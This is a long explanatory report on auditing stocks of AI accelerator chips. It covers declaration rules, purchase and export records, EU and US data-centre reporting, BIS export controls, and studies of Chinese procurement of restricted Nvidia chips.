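# Auditing AI computing hardware: how far declarations and purchase records can be relied on

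## What an audit of AI computing hardware has to establish

An audit of AI computing hardware is an independent check on how many AI chips an organisation or a country holds, which models they are and where they are. The auditor may be a government agency, a private firm or, under some proposed treaties, an international inspectorate. Audits usually start from declarations and procurement records. A declaration is the holder's own statement of what equipment it has, where and on what date. A procurement record is any document from a purchase, such as a tender, a contract, an invoice or a delivery note. Either can be wrong, and chips that a holder bought through a middleman and never declared may appear in neither.

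### Chips, servers and the unit of count

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training or running AI models. Examples include Nvidia's H100 and B200, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. These chips are rarely used alone. A typical H100 server holds eight of them, along with ordinary processors, memory and network cards, and a rack holds several such servers. Newer designs pack the chips more tightly. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, puts 72 accelerators in one rack.

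This nesting complicates counting, because an accelerator, a server and a rack can each have a serial number. An auditor can work out the number of accelerators from an invoice for a hundred servers only if the servers' configuration is known. The US Army has had a similar problem. *Build readiness through auditing success* (Heflin, DeBenedetto and Scarlett, 2020) describes Army systems in which every component had a serial number plate but the system as a whole had none, which caused trouble for both units and auditors.

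A bare count also treats an old chip and a new one as equals. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent (H100e), a unit that converts different chips into the number of H100s with the same peak calculating speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from a research group that estimates sales from company reports and analysts' figures, makes the conversion like this:

H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

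Speed here means the number of 8-bit operations per second given in a chip's specification. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy because chips in use can fall short of their specifications by different amounts.

Counting chips and measuring computing power can give quite different results. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, relayed an Epoch AI estimate that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of their computing power. By that estimate, an average chip in China has roughly half the computing power of an average chip elsewhere. An audit needs both units. Serial numbers identify individual chips, so the auditor has to match chip by chip and should convert to H100e only afterwards.

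An audit also has to establish who owns the chips. A compute stock here means the accelerators that an organisation or country holds at a given date. Rented computing is a separate quantity, and some of the best-known AI companies rent nearly all the computing they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e in December 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. OpenAI owned very little of that hardware and rented the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. If an auditor had asked OpenAI for a list of its own chips, an honest list would have left out nearly all the hardware it used.

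### Why governments want a count

Export controls are the most immediate reason to audit AI hardware. The United States restricts sales of advanced accelerators to China and some other destinations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers the rules. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that once chips leave the exporter's control, a buyer abroad can resell them, transfer them or build them into a larger cluster. Moving chips to a user, place or purpose other than the declared or licensed one is called diversion. An inspector who visits the buyer can detect diversion reliably only with a record of which chips should be there. The quantities in BIS's licence applications and export filings are totals of past shipments rather than a current inventory.

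Governments may also want a count to police AI development itself, at home or under a treaty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines what it would take to verify a ban on training runs above a certain size. The verifier first locates the chips, then accounts for what each has been doing, and finally argues that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. Each chip the verifier fails to locate weakens that argument. Small sites matter too, because developers may be able to spread one training run over many of them. Scher and Thiergart give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that might need monitoring. They think many of the same mechanisms would serve domestic regulation.

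They also recommend tracking chips and their supply chain rather than searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so there are few places to watch, whereas a covert data centre may be hard to spot. Under their scheme, the verifier establishes where the chips are at one moment, either through self-reports and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then monitors the chips from that point on. An error in the initial count would carry through all the later monitoring.

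### Existence and completeness

Financial auditors split the problem into two questions: whether everything on the list is really there (existence), and whether everything that is there is on the list (completeness). The tests for these run in opposite directions, from the list to the items for existence and from the items to the list for completeness.

The Army's audits of its own equipment test both existence and completeness. To test existence, as Heflin and colleagues explain, auditors take entries from the property records, go to where each item should be and compare its data plate with the entry. The Army calls this book-to-floor. To test completeness, they pick items at random in a unit's area, copy the serial number and other details from each data plate, and look for the items in the records. A Department of Defense checklist for commanders includes both samples, along with papers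 to support every sale, issue or disposal of an item that is no longer in the records.

The direction matters because a sample drawn from a list cannot contain anything the list omits. An auditor could check every entry, find every chip in its rack, and still know nothing about an unlisted building across town, so more inspectors or a larger sample would not help.

Floor-to-book testing covers only the sites an auditor can visit. Army auditors, for example, choose items in places the Army shows them. To detect an undeclared building, an auditor needs a source outside the holder's control. Suppliers' delivery notes are the obvious candidate, because the auditor can check whether each delivery appears in the declaration. Public maps of data centres are much less complete. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that Epoch AI had mapped more than 60 very large sites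 by July 2026, equal to about 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power, a figure that includes sites still under construction.

Comparing totals is no substitute for either test. If an operator secretly ships 500 declared chips abroad and secretly takes in 500 others, its declared total is still correct, even though a thousand chips are out of place. Only matching individual chips to the declaration would reveal this.

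Whether existence or completeness matters more depends on the audit's purpose. An exporting government that licensed 5,000 chips for a data centre in Malaysia mostly wants to know whether those chips are still there, which is a question of existence. A party to a treaty that caps computing power worries about chips its rival never declared, so completeness matters more to it and is also harder to establish.

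Nuclear inspectors call the pair correctness and completeness. Correctness is a little wider than existence, since it also covers whether the quantity and composition of the material match the description. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states keep nuclear material out of weapons, has to address both under its standard comprehensive agreements. The agency's safeguards glossary, IAEA (2022), tasks inspectors with detecting both the diversion of declared material and the presence of undeclared material anywhere in the state. It defines undeclared material as material that a state was required to declare but did not. Likewise, a chip that the rules exempt from declaration is not missing from the list, however large the exemption.

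Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that a nuclear inspection system designed around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, and was reformed only after it missed Iraq's. Baker found no known major failure in the stronger system that followed, which is encouraging, although an undiscovered failure would not be counted. The IAEA has acknowledged in its Bulletin that nobody can deal effectively with the completeness of a state's declarations without a high level of cooperation from that state, and a state with something to hide has the least reason to cooperate.

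### How equipment escapes the record

An untracked channel is a route by which equipment arrives without a record that the auditor can obtain. A reseller in Singapore may keep complete records, but its sales are still untracked for an inspector who has no power to demand them. Most of these routes are ordinary commerce, which people use without trying to hide anything.

- Resale through intermediaries. Chip makers sell much of their output through server builders, distributors and resellers, so the maker's own books may stop at the first buyer. Avellar and Grunewald describe the resellers as a diffuse network of smaller firms around the world.
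- Shell buyers. A company with no real business signs the contract on behalf of an owner it conceals. The invoice is genuine and the name on it is useless.
- Chips bundled into larger contracts. A customer orders a finished data centre or a complete research facility at a single price, and the contract contains no parts list.
- Purchases outside official contracts. A laboratory pays a local dealer out of a grant, or a department draws on a separate budget. An auditor who reads the organisation's published tenders will find no trace of either.
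- Transfers between affiliates. A parent company buys the servers and a subsidiary or joint venture runs them. Nothing has been sold at the second step, so there may be no invoice. Epoch AI warns that some of the computing power it attributes to technology companies may in fact have joint owners, such as outside investors.
- Second-hand sales. The original delivery note still carries the first owner's name years after the chips have moved on. Epoch AI's sales totals make no deduction for retired chips, on the ground that the effect on the cumulative stock is probably small. For a single company that has just replaced its old fleet, it could be large.
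- Home-made chips. A company that designs its own accelerators and pays a factory to make them never buys a finished accelerator on the open market. Meta and Microsoft both have such programmes. Epoch AI leaves them out of its ownership data, noting that they produce far fewer chips than Google's and Amazon's.

A gap in the record is therefore weak evidence of bad faith, since some gaps come from carelessness. Heflin and colleagues list wrong serial numbers among the Army's greatest audit problems, along with units that left their paperwork until the week of the visit. The Army has a sensible rule for such cases. Property officers correct an obvious slip with an administrative adjustment, but an error of more than two characters, or any sign of loss or substitution, calls for an investigation.

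Timing also produces large, innocent gaps. Chip makers record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, who may be a server assembler, and the finished machines may not start running until weeks or months later. Epoch AI estimated that makers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million were in operation, leaving a fifth of the computing power sold not yet in use. The whole difference comes from an assumed lag of one quarter between sale and use.

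Concealment is harder to detect, because the person responsible knows how the auditor works. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators had already shipped servers illegally to China and set out non-working replicas in their place, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. An inspector who only checked serial numbers against a list would have accepted the replicas.

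An auditor can estimate the rate of careless errors from a random sample because those errors are scattered throughout the list. If 2% of the sample has wrong serial numbers, about 2% of the whole list probably does too. But hidden chips are kept where the person hiding them expects nobody to look, so an auditor learns very little about those places from a clean sample taken somewhere else.

### An operator with 11,200 accelerators

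An invented example illustrates the two questions and can be used to try out each later step of an audit. An operator started with no accelerators and now declares 10,000, all of one model and at one site. Suppliers' records show that it took delivery of 11,000 and retired 200. The book balance, which is opening stock plus recorded arrivals minus recorded departures, is therefore 10,800. The difference of 800 between the book balance and the declaration is called the unexplained difference.

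The auditor knows only this much. In reality, 100 of the declared units are gone, and there is no record of their removal. The operator keeps 800 of the recorded units at an undeclared second site, and another 500 units reached that site through an untracked channel.

| Accelerators | Declared | Implied by suppliers' records | Really held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present at the declared site | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
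| Declared but gone | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Recorded, at the undeclared site | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Unrecorded, at the undeclared site | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,800 | 11,200 |

The declaration does well on existence, since 99% of the units it lists are there. But it is incomplete, because it omits 1,300 of the 11,200 units that the operator holds, or nearly 12%.

Checking every unit on the declared list against the floor reveals the 100 missing units. Checking the floor against the list reveals nothing, since all 9,900 units in the building are on it. Comparing suppliers' records with the list reveals the 800 units left off it, but not where they are. None of these checks reveals the last 500, which nobody recorded. An auditor who ignored the declaration and took the book balance as the true stock would still be 400 short. The shortfall would be 500 if the balance did not still include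 the 100 missing units.

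## Deciding what must be declared, and how well declarations have worked

Whoever writes the rules for a declaration has to decide which chips count, how small a holding must be to go unreported, who fills in the form, how to treat chips in storage, which date the answers refer to and how much detail to ask for. These choices determine how many chips an honest holder may leave out.

### The choices in a declaration

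A rule can define the chips to be declared by listing models or by setting a performance cut-off. A list goes out of date whenever a manufacturer launches a new product, and it may omit high-end gaming cards, which can also run AI models. A performance cut-off needs updating less often. BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800. Any per-chip cut-off still leaves out chips just below it, even in large numbers. A rule that covers only chips a company has "purchased" would also miss the accelerators that Google designs for itself.

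Size thresholds spare small holders the paperwork, but larger operators can avoid reporting by splitting their chips between sites. The EU's energy-reporting scheme for data centres starts at 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, according to EUDCA, the European data-centre trade association. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 400 chips. Under such a rule, the operator in the invented example could spread its 1,300 undeclared chips over four buildings, 325 in each, and report none of them. BIS tries to prevent this in its newest rule by adding together "linked data centers" that share computing resources or workloads, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Four buildings working on unrelated jobs might still count separately. A threshold on the organisation's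 whole stock, including subsidiaries, would be harder to avoid.

The EU scheme requires data centre operators to report. This works for electricity, which the operator pays for, but many operators rent space to tenants who bring their own servers, and the operator may not know what is in the racks. A legal advisory on Mondaq warns that these operators may have assumed US export controls on their tenants' chips did not concern them, and that this may no longer be true. If only owners report, the auditor does not learn who uses the chips, which is the same problem as with OpenAI. If both owners and operators report, many chips will be listed twice. The auditor can use serial numbers to remove the duplicates and to find chips that only one of them listed, which are worth investigating.

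Chips in storage are easy to lose track of, and a rule limited to equipment "in operation" would miss new chips not yet switched on. Spares and broken units raise a similar problem, because a holder can write off a working chip as scrap. The safest rule is to count every unit as held until the holder can document its sale or destruction.

The choice of reference date can also create gaps. EU operators report by 15 May on the previous calendar year, so a chip installed in January 2025 need not appear until May 2026. A single annual snapshot would also let a holder lend out chips in December and take them back in January. If two affiliates report on different dates, they can pass the same chips between them so that neither declares them. All holders therefore need the same reference date, and the rule has to assign chips in transit to somebody, most simply to whoever owns them that day.

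The last choice is whether companies must declare totals or serial numbers. Serial numbers let an auditor catch swaps that a total would hide, but a competitor or a foreign government may learn a good deal about a company's suppliers and sites from a full list. A workable compromise is to send totals to the regulator and keep the serial list on site for inspectors, but then nobody can spot the same chip in two companies' declarations without visiting both.

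### The same stock in different units

China's official figure for its national computing power stood at 1,882 exaflops in press reports of April 2026. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second, which sounds precise, but a chip performs operations on short numbers much faster than on long ones. The number of chips behind the total therefore depends heavily on the number format:

| If the 1,882 exaflops count | Peak speed of one H100 (trillion operations per second) | H100s needed |
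|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations | 1,979 | 0.95 million |
| 16-bit operations | 989 | 1.9 million |
| Ordinary 32-bit operations | 67 | 28 million |

The adjustment also works in the other direction. A set of H100s rated at 1,882 exaflops for 8-bit operations is rated at about 940 for 16-bit operations and only 64 for ordinary 32-bit ones. Manufacturers also advertise speeds twice as high for calculations that skip certain zeros, and using those speeds would halve the number of chips again.

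The 32-bit reading cannot describe a stock of H100-like chips, because 28 million is more than Epoch AI's estimate of all the H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The 16-bit reading is more plausible. Epoch AI puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at about a tenth, which would be 2 million out of 20 million H100e. This supports the 16-bit reading only loosely at best, since the dates differ and a national total may include ordinary processors. Even if the format were settled, an auditor could not use the total to find a missing chip.

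TPP avoids most of this problem because it multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 whether the calculation uses its 8-bit or its 16-bit speed. BIS's newest threshold of 12 million TPP therefore equals about 750 H100s, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays. By contrast, a 2024 BIS proposal on computing clusters set its threshold at 10^20 operations per second, which is about 50,000 H100s in 8-bit operations or 100,000 in 16-bit operations.

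### Europe's data centres and Washington's

No government has yet published results from a compulsory national declaration of AI chips that could serve as a test. The closest analogies are two schemes for data centres in general. Their participants had much weaker motives to conceal than a chip smuggler or a treaty violator would have, so the schemes mainly show how much goes unreported when hardly anyone is trying to cheat.

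The EU's revised Energy Efficiency Directive made larger data centres report their energy use, water use and equipment, with a first deadline of 15 September 2024. About 770 facilities took part. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres* puts this at roughly 36% of an estimated total of more than 2,000 eligible facilities. The article's title applies the respondents' renewable share to the EU as a whole, but operators with good figures may well be the most likely to report. There would be the same temptation to treat a partial chip count as representative.

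Governments caused part of the non-response. Dietrich (2025), in *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention*, found that most countries had still not finished the first round at the end of January 2025. Three had not named a representative to start the process, so their operators could not report to the EU database. Twenty-one had not passed the national rules that reporting required. Many operators also lacked sufficient or accurate data, according to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*.

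The Netherlands published its submissions, which let outsiders compare them with other lists. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre research firm, counted 80 reported facilities there about three months after the original deadline. The Dutch Data Center Association counted 128 data centres in the country, and the commercial directory Cloudscene listed 296. The reported facilities equalled 63% of the first total and 27% of the second, but neither percentage is a true response rate unless the list applied the 500-kilowatt threshold. Only three of the 80 were enterprise data centres, which companies run for their own use. An AI chip declaration could similarly miss universities, banks and other holders whose main business is not computing.

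The second round of reporting, in 2025, had similar problems. The Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) describes that round, which covered 2024, as compromised by worries about confidentiality, with continuing faults in the data. This is a difficulty for anyone designing a chip declaration, because the Dutch comparison was possible only when a government published details, and fear of disclosure is one reason operators hold back. For the EU as a whole, the European Commission offers a dashboard of aggregated figures, which protects operators but gives outsiders little to check.

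The American experience is longer and in some ways worse, given that the declarants were government departments answering to the White House budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In 2010 OMB told 24 agencies to list their data centres and the hardware in them, as part of a drive to close surplus sites. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed the lists in *Data Center Consolidation* (2011). Twenty-three agencies had submitted inventories, and the other had said it owned no data centres. Only one inventory was complete. Fourteen agencies had not listed all their data centres, and 14 gave only partial information about their hardware and its use.

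OMB had not required the agencies to verify their inventories. Officials at the Department of Agriculture interviewed the staff responsible and visited sites anyway, but the Departments of Defense and Energy and NASA confirmed that they had not verified theirs. Some of NASA's information was estimated. The national total fell from 2,094 data centres to 1,590 within a year because five agencies revised their numbers, although someone who saw only the totals might have concluded that the government had closed about 500 sites.

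A year later, the inventories had improved only a little. GAO's *Data Center Consolidation* (2012) reported that the total had risen to almost 2,900 data centers and that three agencies had complete inventories. Eight still gave only partial information about their servers. Some agencies said that the information was unavailable at certain facilities or that they were still developing it.

Redefining "data centre" then changed the count far more than any error had. In 2010 a federal data centre meant a room larger than 500 square feet that met strict availability standards. OMB later widened the definition to rooms of any size, and eWeek's *Government Making Progress With Data Center Consolidation* gives a total of 10,584 by November 2015. In June 2019 OMB narrowed the definition. GAO's *Data Center Optimization* (2020) found that the 2019 change had removed about 2,000 facilities from the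 reporting requirement, many of which would keep operating. A year later GAO estimated that about 4,500 were excluded.

OMB had told agencies to stop counting spaces not designed as data centres. Data Center Dynamics reports that this excluded five large Social Security Administration sites, each more than 8,000 square feet. A converted warehouse full of AI chips would not have to be declared under a rule written the same way.

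### What US law requires in December 2026

The United States has no general rule that makes holders of AI chips declare their stock. Its export rules require companies to keep records of transactions, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that the general recordkeeping provision does not include inventory logs. BIS therefore has no automatic access to a list of the chips now in a foreign data centre, though individual licences and government agreements can require reporting.

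The closest thing to a stock declaration was the Data Center Validated End User programme. Created in 2024, it let an approved foreign data centre receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that US officials might inspect the site and that exporters had to obtain an end-use certificate from the data centre. The data centre could move the chips only to another of its own authorised locations, not to anyone else in the same country. Avellar and Grunewald add that participants had to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

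BIS abolished that programme, the special authorisation for data centres, on 19 November 2026. The same interim final rule removed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS had never enforced. The general validated end-user programme survives. Some proposals, including Avellar and Grunewald's, cite the data-centre programme's inventory logs as a duty BIS already imposes, but that duty has now been repealed.

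The main purpose of the same rule, set out in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is to control data centres abroad that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports to BIS each month.

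Those monthly reports come closer to a useful record than anything in the general rules. According to the National Law Review, they include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the export classification, the product name and stock code, the TPP, the quantity and the date. The list does not include serial numbers. The reports also cover transactions rather than holdings, so BIS could add up recorded arrivals at American-owned sites in five countries but could not tell whether the chips were still there a year later.

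For other data centres, BIS relies mainly on suppliers to question them. It expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns those customers. A supplier must also warn the recipient that a later change to a restricted use needs BIS's permission. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the licensing duty applies to anyone who possesses the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. The law firm also doubts that BIS has statutory authority for every part of the rule, because BIS previously advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its regulations.

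Sales to China itself have a separate procedure. Under a January 2026 rule, exporters of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 can apply for licences case by case. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) include a certificate that total shipments of the product to China and Macau are at most half of those to American end users. A qualified outside laboratory must also review every shipment before it leaves the United States, which provides an independent check on the contents, but only at departure.

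In July, BIS decided to let the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies there receive advanced chips without licences (BIS, *News and Updates*, 2026). These shipments can still leave an export filing, but auditors lose the licence application as a second record of the intended recipient.

In the United States, BIS proposed in September 2024 that companies training the largest models or holding large computing clusters report to it every quarter. The proposal carried out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finalised the proposal, and the November 2026 rule does not revive it. Malaysia may now go further than the United States in one respect. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their power use and their imports of GPUs (graphics processors, the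 type that includes most AI accelerators), according to The Vanguard USA.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

Non-response is the easiest failure to detect if the auditor has an independent list of who should have answered. The Dutch industry lists worked imperfectly for this purpose, and for AI chips the customer lists of manufacturers and distributors would work better. Fines for late filing make sense once the reporting system works, but they would have been unreasonable in EU countries whose operators had no way to report. Suppliers can also put pressure on data centres by withholding the next delivery. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that, under the November rule, it is a warning sign if a data centre refuses or is unable to provide enough information about its customers. WilmerHale reads the rule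 more strictly and thinks the supplier is then presumed to know of a violation. Under either reading, a data centre that doesn't answer can lose its supply of chips, which probably matters more to it than a modest fine.

Penalties don't resolve differences in definitions, since everyone may be following the rule they were given. The remedy is to publish the definition with worked examples and keep it stable. When it has to change, the regulator can collect one round of declarations under both the old and new wording, so that a drop in the total caused by the change is not mistaken for a drop in the amount of hardware. GAO similarly recommended that agencies keep reporting the federal facilities that OMB had reclassified, but OMB had not acted by the time of GAO's 2021 report.

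Holders should check their declarations for honest errors before submitting them. GAO has long advised agencies to explain how they verified their data and to disclose its limitations. Declaration rules for AI chips could likewise require holders to state which entries come from a physical count, which from a purchasing database, and which from a guess. Checking a small random sample of each kind would then show how far to trust it. Heavy fines for honest mistakes would be counterproductive, because they would discourage a holder who discovers 40 wrong serial numbers from reporting them.

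Concealment must carry real penalties. The maximum civil penalty for an export-control violation is about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and, according to Mondaq's advisory, individuals in criminal cases face up to 20 years in prison. In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay BIS the maximum civil penalty, about $252 million, for illegally exporting some $126 million of chip-making machinery to China. Bosch, which reported its own violations, agreed in June to a BIS penalty equal to half the value of its shipments. Other differences between the cases may account for part of the gap, but a company deciding whether to report its own violations will notice it.

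Even the maximum penalty deters only if detection is reasonably likely. Suppose a reseller can make a profit equal to half the chips' value by diverting them and risks a fine of twice their value. The expected fine exceeds the profit only if the chance of being caught is above 25%. The threat of prison adds to the deterrent for individuals within reach of American courts, but many resellers and shell companies are beyond that reach. The declaration itself does not make detection more likely, because a holder who is hiding chips will submit a plausible form on time. Outside records, such as suppliers' deliveries, customs entries or electricity bills, can make it more likely.

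## Reading purchase records and following equipment through the supply chain

A chip may pass through several suppliers on its way to a data centre, and each one's books cover only its own purchases and sales.

### From the designer to the user

Nvidia designs its accelerators, pays other companies to manufacture them and, according to Avellar and Grunewald, sells them by several routes. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, HPE and Taiwan's Gigabyte, which assemble the chips into servers and racks. The rest buy through distributors, only a few of which are large (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics). Distributors usually sell to resellers and rarely deal with the end customer.

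On the longest of these routes, a chip changes hands four times:

| Hand-over | Documents it normally leaves | What US officials can see |
|---|---|---|
| Designer to server builder | Purchase order, invoice, delivery note | Nvidia's copies, on request |
| Server builder to distributor | Invoice, end-use statement, carrier's papers, any export licence | Licences and US export filings directly, other papers on request |
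| Distributor to reseller | Invoice, warehouse receipt | Little, if both companies are abroad |
| Reseller to user | Contract, delivery note, the data centre's intake record | Usually nothing without help from the local government |

The export filing is the easiest record for BIS to consult. Before goods leave the United States, the exporter files the shipment's details electronically, and BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can all read them. Outside auditors can see them only if BIS shares them. But a server that Gigabyte builds in Taiwan and ships to Malaysia normally produces no American filing, because it isn't shipped from the United States. The records of that shipment are Taiwanese and Malaysian customs entries and the companies' own documents.

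The original seller's liability usually ends well before the end of the supply chain. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for a later resale only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. BIS interprets knowledge fairly strictly. A seller that sees a warning sign must ask questions, and it may not avoid information in order to stay ignorant. Still, a company that asked sensible questions and received convincing lies has probably broken no rule. The foreign reseller is also liable, because US export law still applies to the goods after they leave the country. BIS can fine the reseller on its own, but a criminal case requires a Justice Department indictment and then an extradition.

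Companies and governments along the supply chain tend to place responsibility on one another. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). According to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *伺服器遭轉賣上海？*, people in Taiwan's server industry consider it impractical for a server builder to track a rack after selling it, and think Nvidia is better placed to do so because it has the final say on which customers to approve. Malaysia's trade minister has asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its checks on them. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) adds that the Malaysian government admits it has no specific law against physically re-exporting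 chips.

### Checking the seller's documents

Avellar and Grunewald describe a documentation check that starts with a random sample of exported chips. For each chip, the reviewer compares the licence, export filing, invoice, purchase order and end-use statement, looking for discrepancies in the parties, quantities or destination. The reviewer then checks the carrier's tracking data, the waybill or bill of lading (the carrier's description of the goods and the parties) and the warehouse's receiving report to see whether the goods moved as declared. Language models could do much of the reading.

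Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of this check as low and that of on-site inspection as high. One reason is the check's narrow scope. Following every chip through every intermediary would involve too many companies in too many jurisdictions, so they would limit the check to direct sales by US companies and their foreign subsidiaries. That leaves out the customers' customers, which is where Huang says the smuggling happens. The other reasons are that people can forge documents and hide the true buyer behind layers of companies. They think the check on its own would work only against violators of low to moderate sophistication.

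Because the sample comes from the seller's list of exports, this check also tests only whether the listed items exist. But it is cheap, doesn't require anyone to enter a data centre, and produces the list of serial numbers that an inspector will need later. Tracking data deserve particular attention because the carrier creates them, so a smuggler would need the carrier's help or a good forgery to make them match a false invoice.

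### Chinese tenders and contracts

Researchers who cannot see sellers' records have started with buyers' records instead. Chinese universities, government bodies and even military units publish many of their tenders and contract awards. US law barred sellers from supplying restricted chips to China, but Chinese law did not forbid buying them, so buyers often had little reason to disguise what they wanted.

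C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, examined contracts dated from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. It found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for 11.9 million yuan (about $1.7 million), or roughly $30,000 a chip. That many chips would fill seven ordinary servers. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* says the chips were often part of large orders covering many products, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. The full report, C4ADS (2026), says the findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention.

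The examples C4ADS published also show that such records need careful reading. A state-owned telecommunications institute awarded a contract for four A100s, an older Nvidia accelerator. Shanghai Maritime University had only issued a tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards, and had not yet chosen a supplier. The entry for Minzu University is for a "facial recognition server", with no chip named. Only the institute's contract clearly belongs in a count of accelerators bought, and even that does not show that the chips arrived.

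WireScreen, a business-intelligence firm that maps Chinese companies, worked on a much larger scale. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (the PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's military), Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies, including shell companies and firms that rent out computing. About 500 of the records showed military units trying to obtain Nvidia hardware between 2019 and 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*, which relays New York Times reporting. The United States first restricted these chips in 2022, so the total is not a count of violations.

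Costello's research is not a count of purchases either. According to its title, the PLA "continued procuring" the chips, but The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes the same research as a record of attempts to buy them. An auditor should prefer the second description until there is a contract or delivery note.

WireScreen presented stronger evidence of this kind in *Deep Learning* (2026), its later study of Tsinghua University, one of China's leading AI research centres. The study covers only 54 records from November 2025 to May 2026, but they include contracts Tsinghua awarded for A100s, H100s and RTX 5090 gaming cards. Some suppliers were established companies, and others had only recently been incorporated. By comparing owners, managers and shared identifiers, WireScreen also linked the suppliers to many firms that never appear in the procurement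 filings. Those links may be more useful to an auditor than the chip count, because they suggest which companies' records to request next.

Press reviews of tenders have added individual cases. A Reuters review, relayed by 3DTested, found that the Harbin Institute of Technology bought a Super Micro system with eight A100s in July 2025 and that Beihang University bought a workstation with four in March 2026. Both universities do defence research. Bloomberg found at least seven universities with military ties seeking H200s, a more powerful chip, and Reuters found an air force medical university seeking eight. Reuters also found a Beihang tender for rented computing at H200 level, which would bring no hardware to the university. A count based on every tender that mentions "H200" would wrongly include these rented chips in Beihang's stock.

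### Orders, deliveries and hidden chips

The widest gap between plans and deliveries concerns Xinjiang, in western China. Bloomberg reporters reviewed investment approvals, tenders and company filings there and in neighbouring Qinghai, and found plans for data centres with about 115,000 H100s and H200s. US officials thought at the time that only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025) reports that people familiar with the black market doubted that any smuggling network could supply more than 100,000. Local governments had approved 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024, but by June 2025 Bloomberg could identify only seven that were under construction or had secured tenders for AI computing. An auditor can use a planned figure like this to decide where to look for chips, but should not include it in the book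 balance.

Even a completed purchase may not be evidence of a breach. In an earlier review of hundreds of tenders, Reuters found that ten Chinese organisations had obtained advanced Nvidia chips between November 2023 and February 2024, after the US tightened its export rules. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that the chips came inside servers made by Super Micro, Dell and Gigabyte. According to the South China Morning Post, the 11 sellers were little-known Chinese retailers, and Reuters could not determine whether they had bought their stock before the rules changed. Whether anyone broke the law depends on the date of import, which tenders seldom give, although a count of China's chips does not need that date.

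Other purchases are missing from these studies, including contracts for complete systems with no parts list. WireScreen often found records of American accelerators inside servers described as "domestic" Chinese systems. Some buyers' names are also withheld from official data, which usually means the buyer is a sensitive, state-controlled organisation, according to The Wire China. Private companies, unlike public bodies, usually do not have to publish their purchases.

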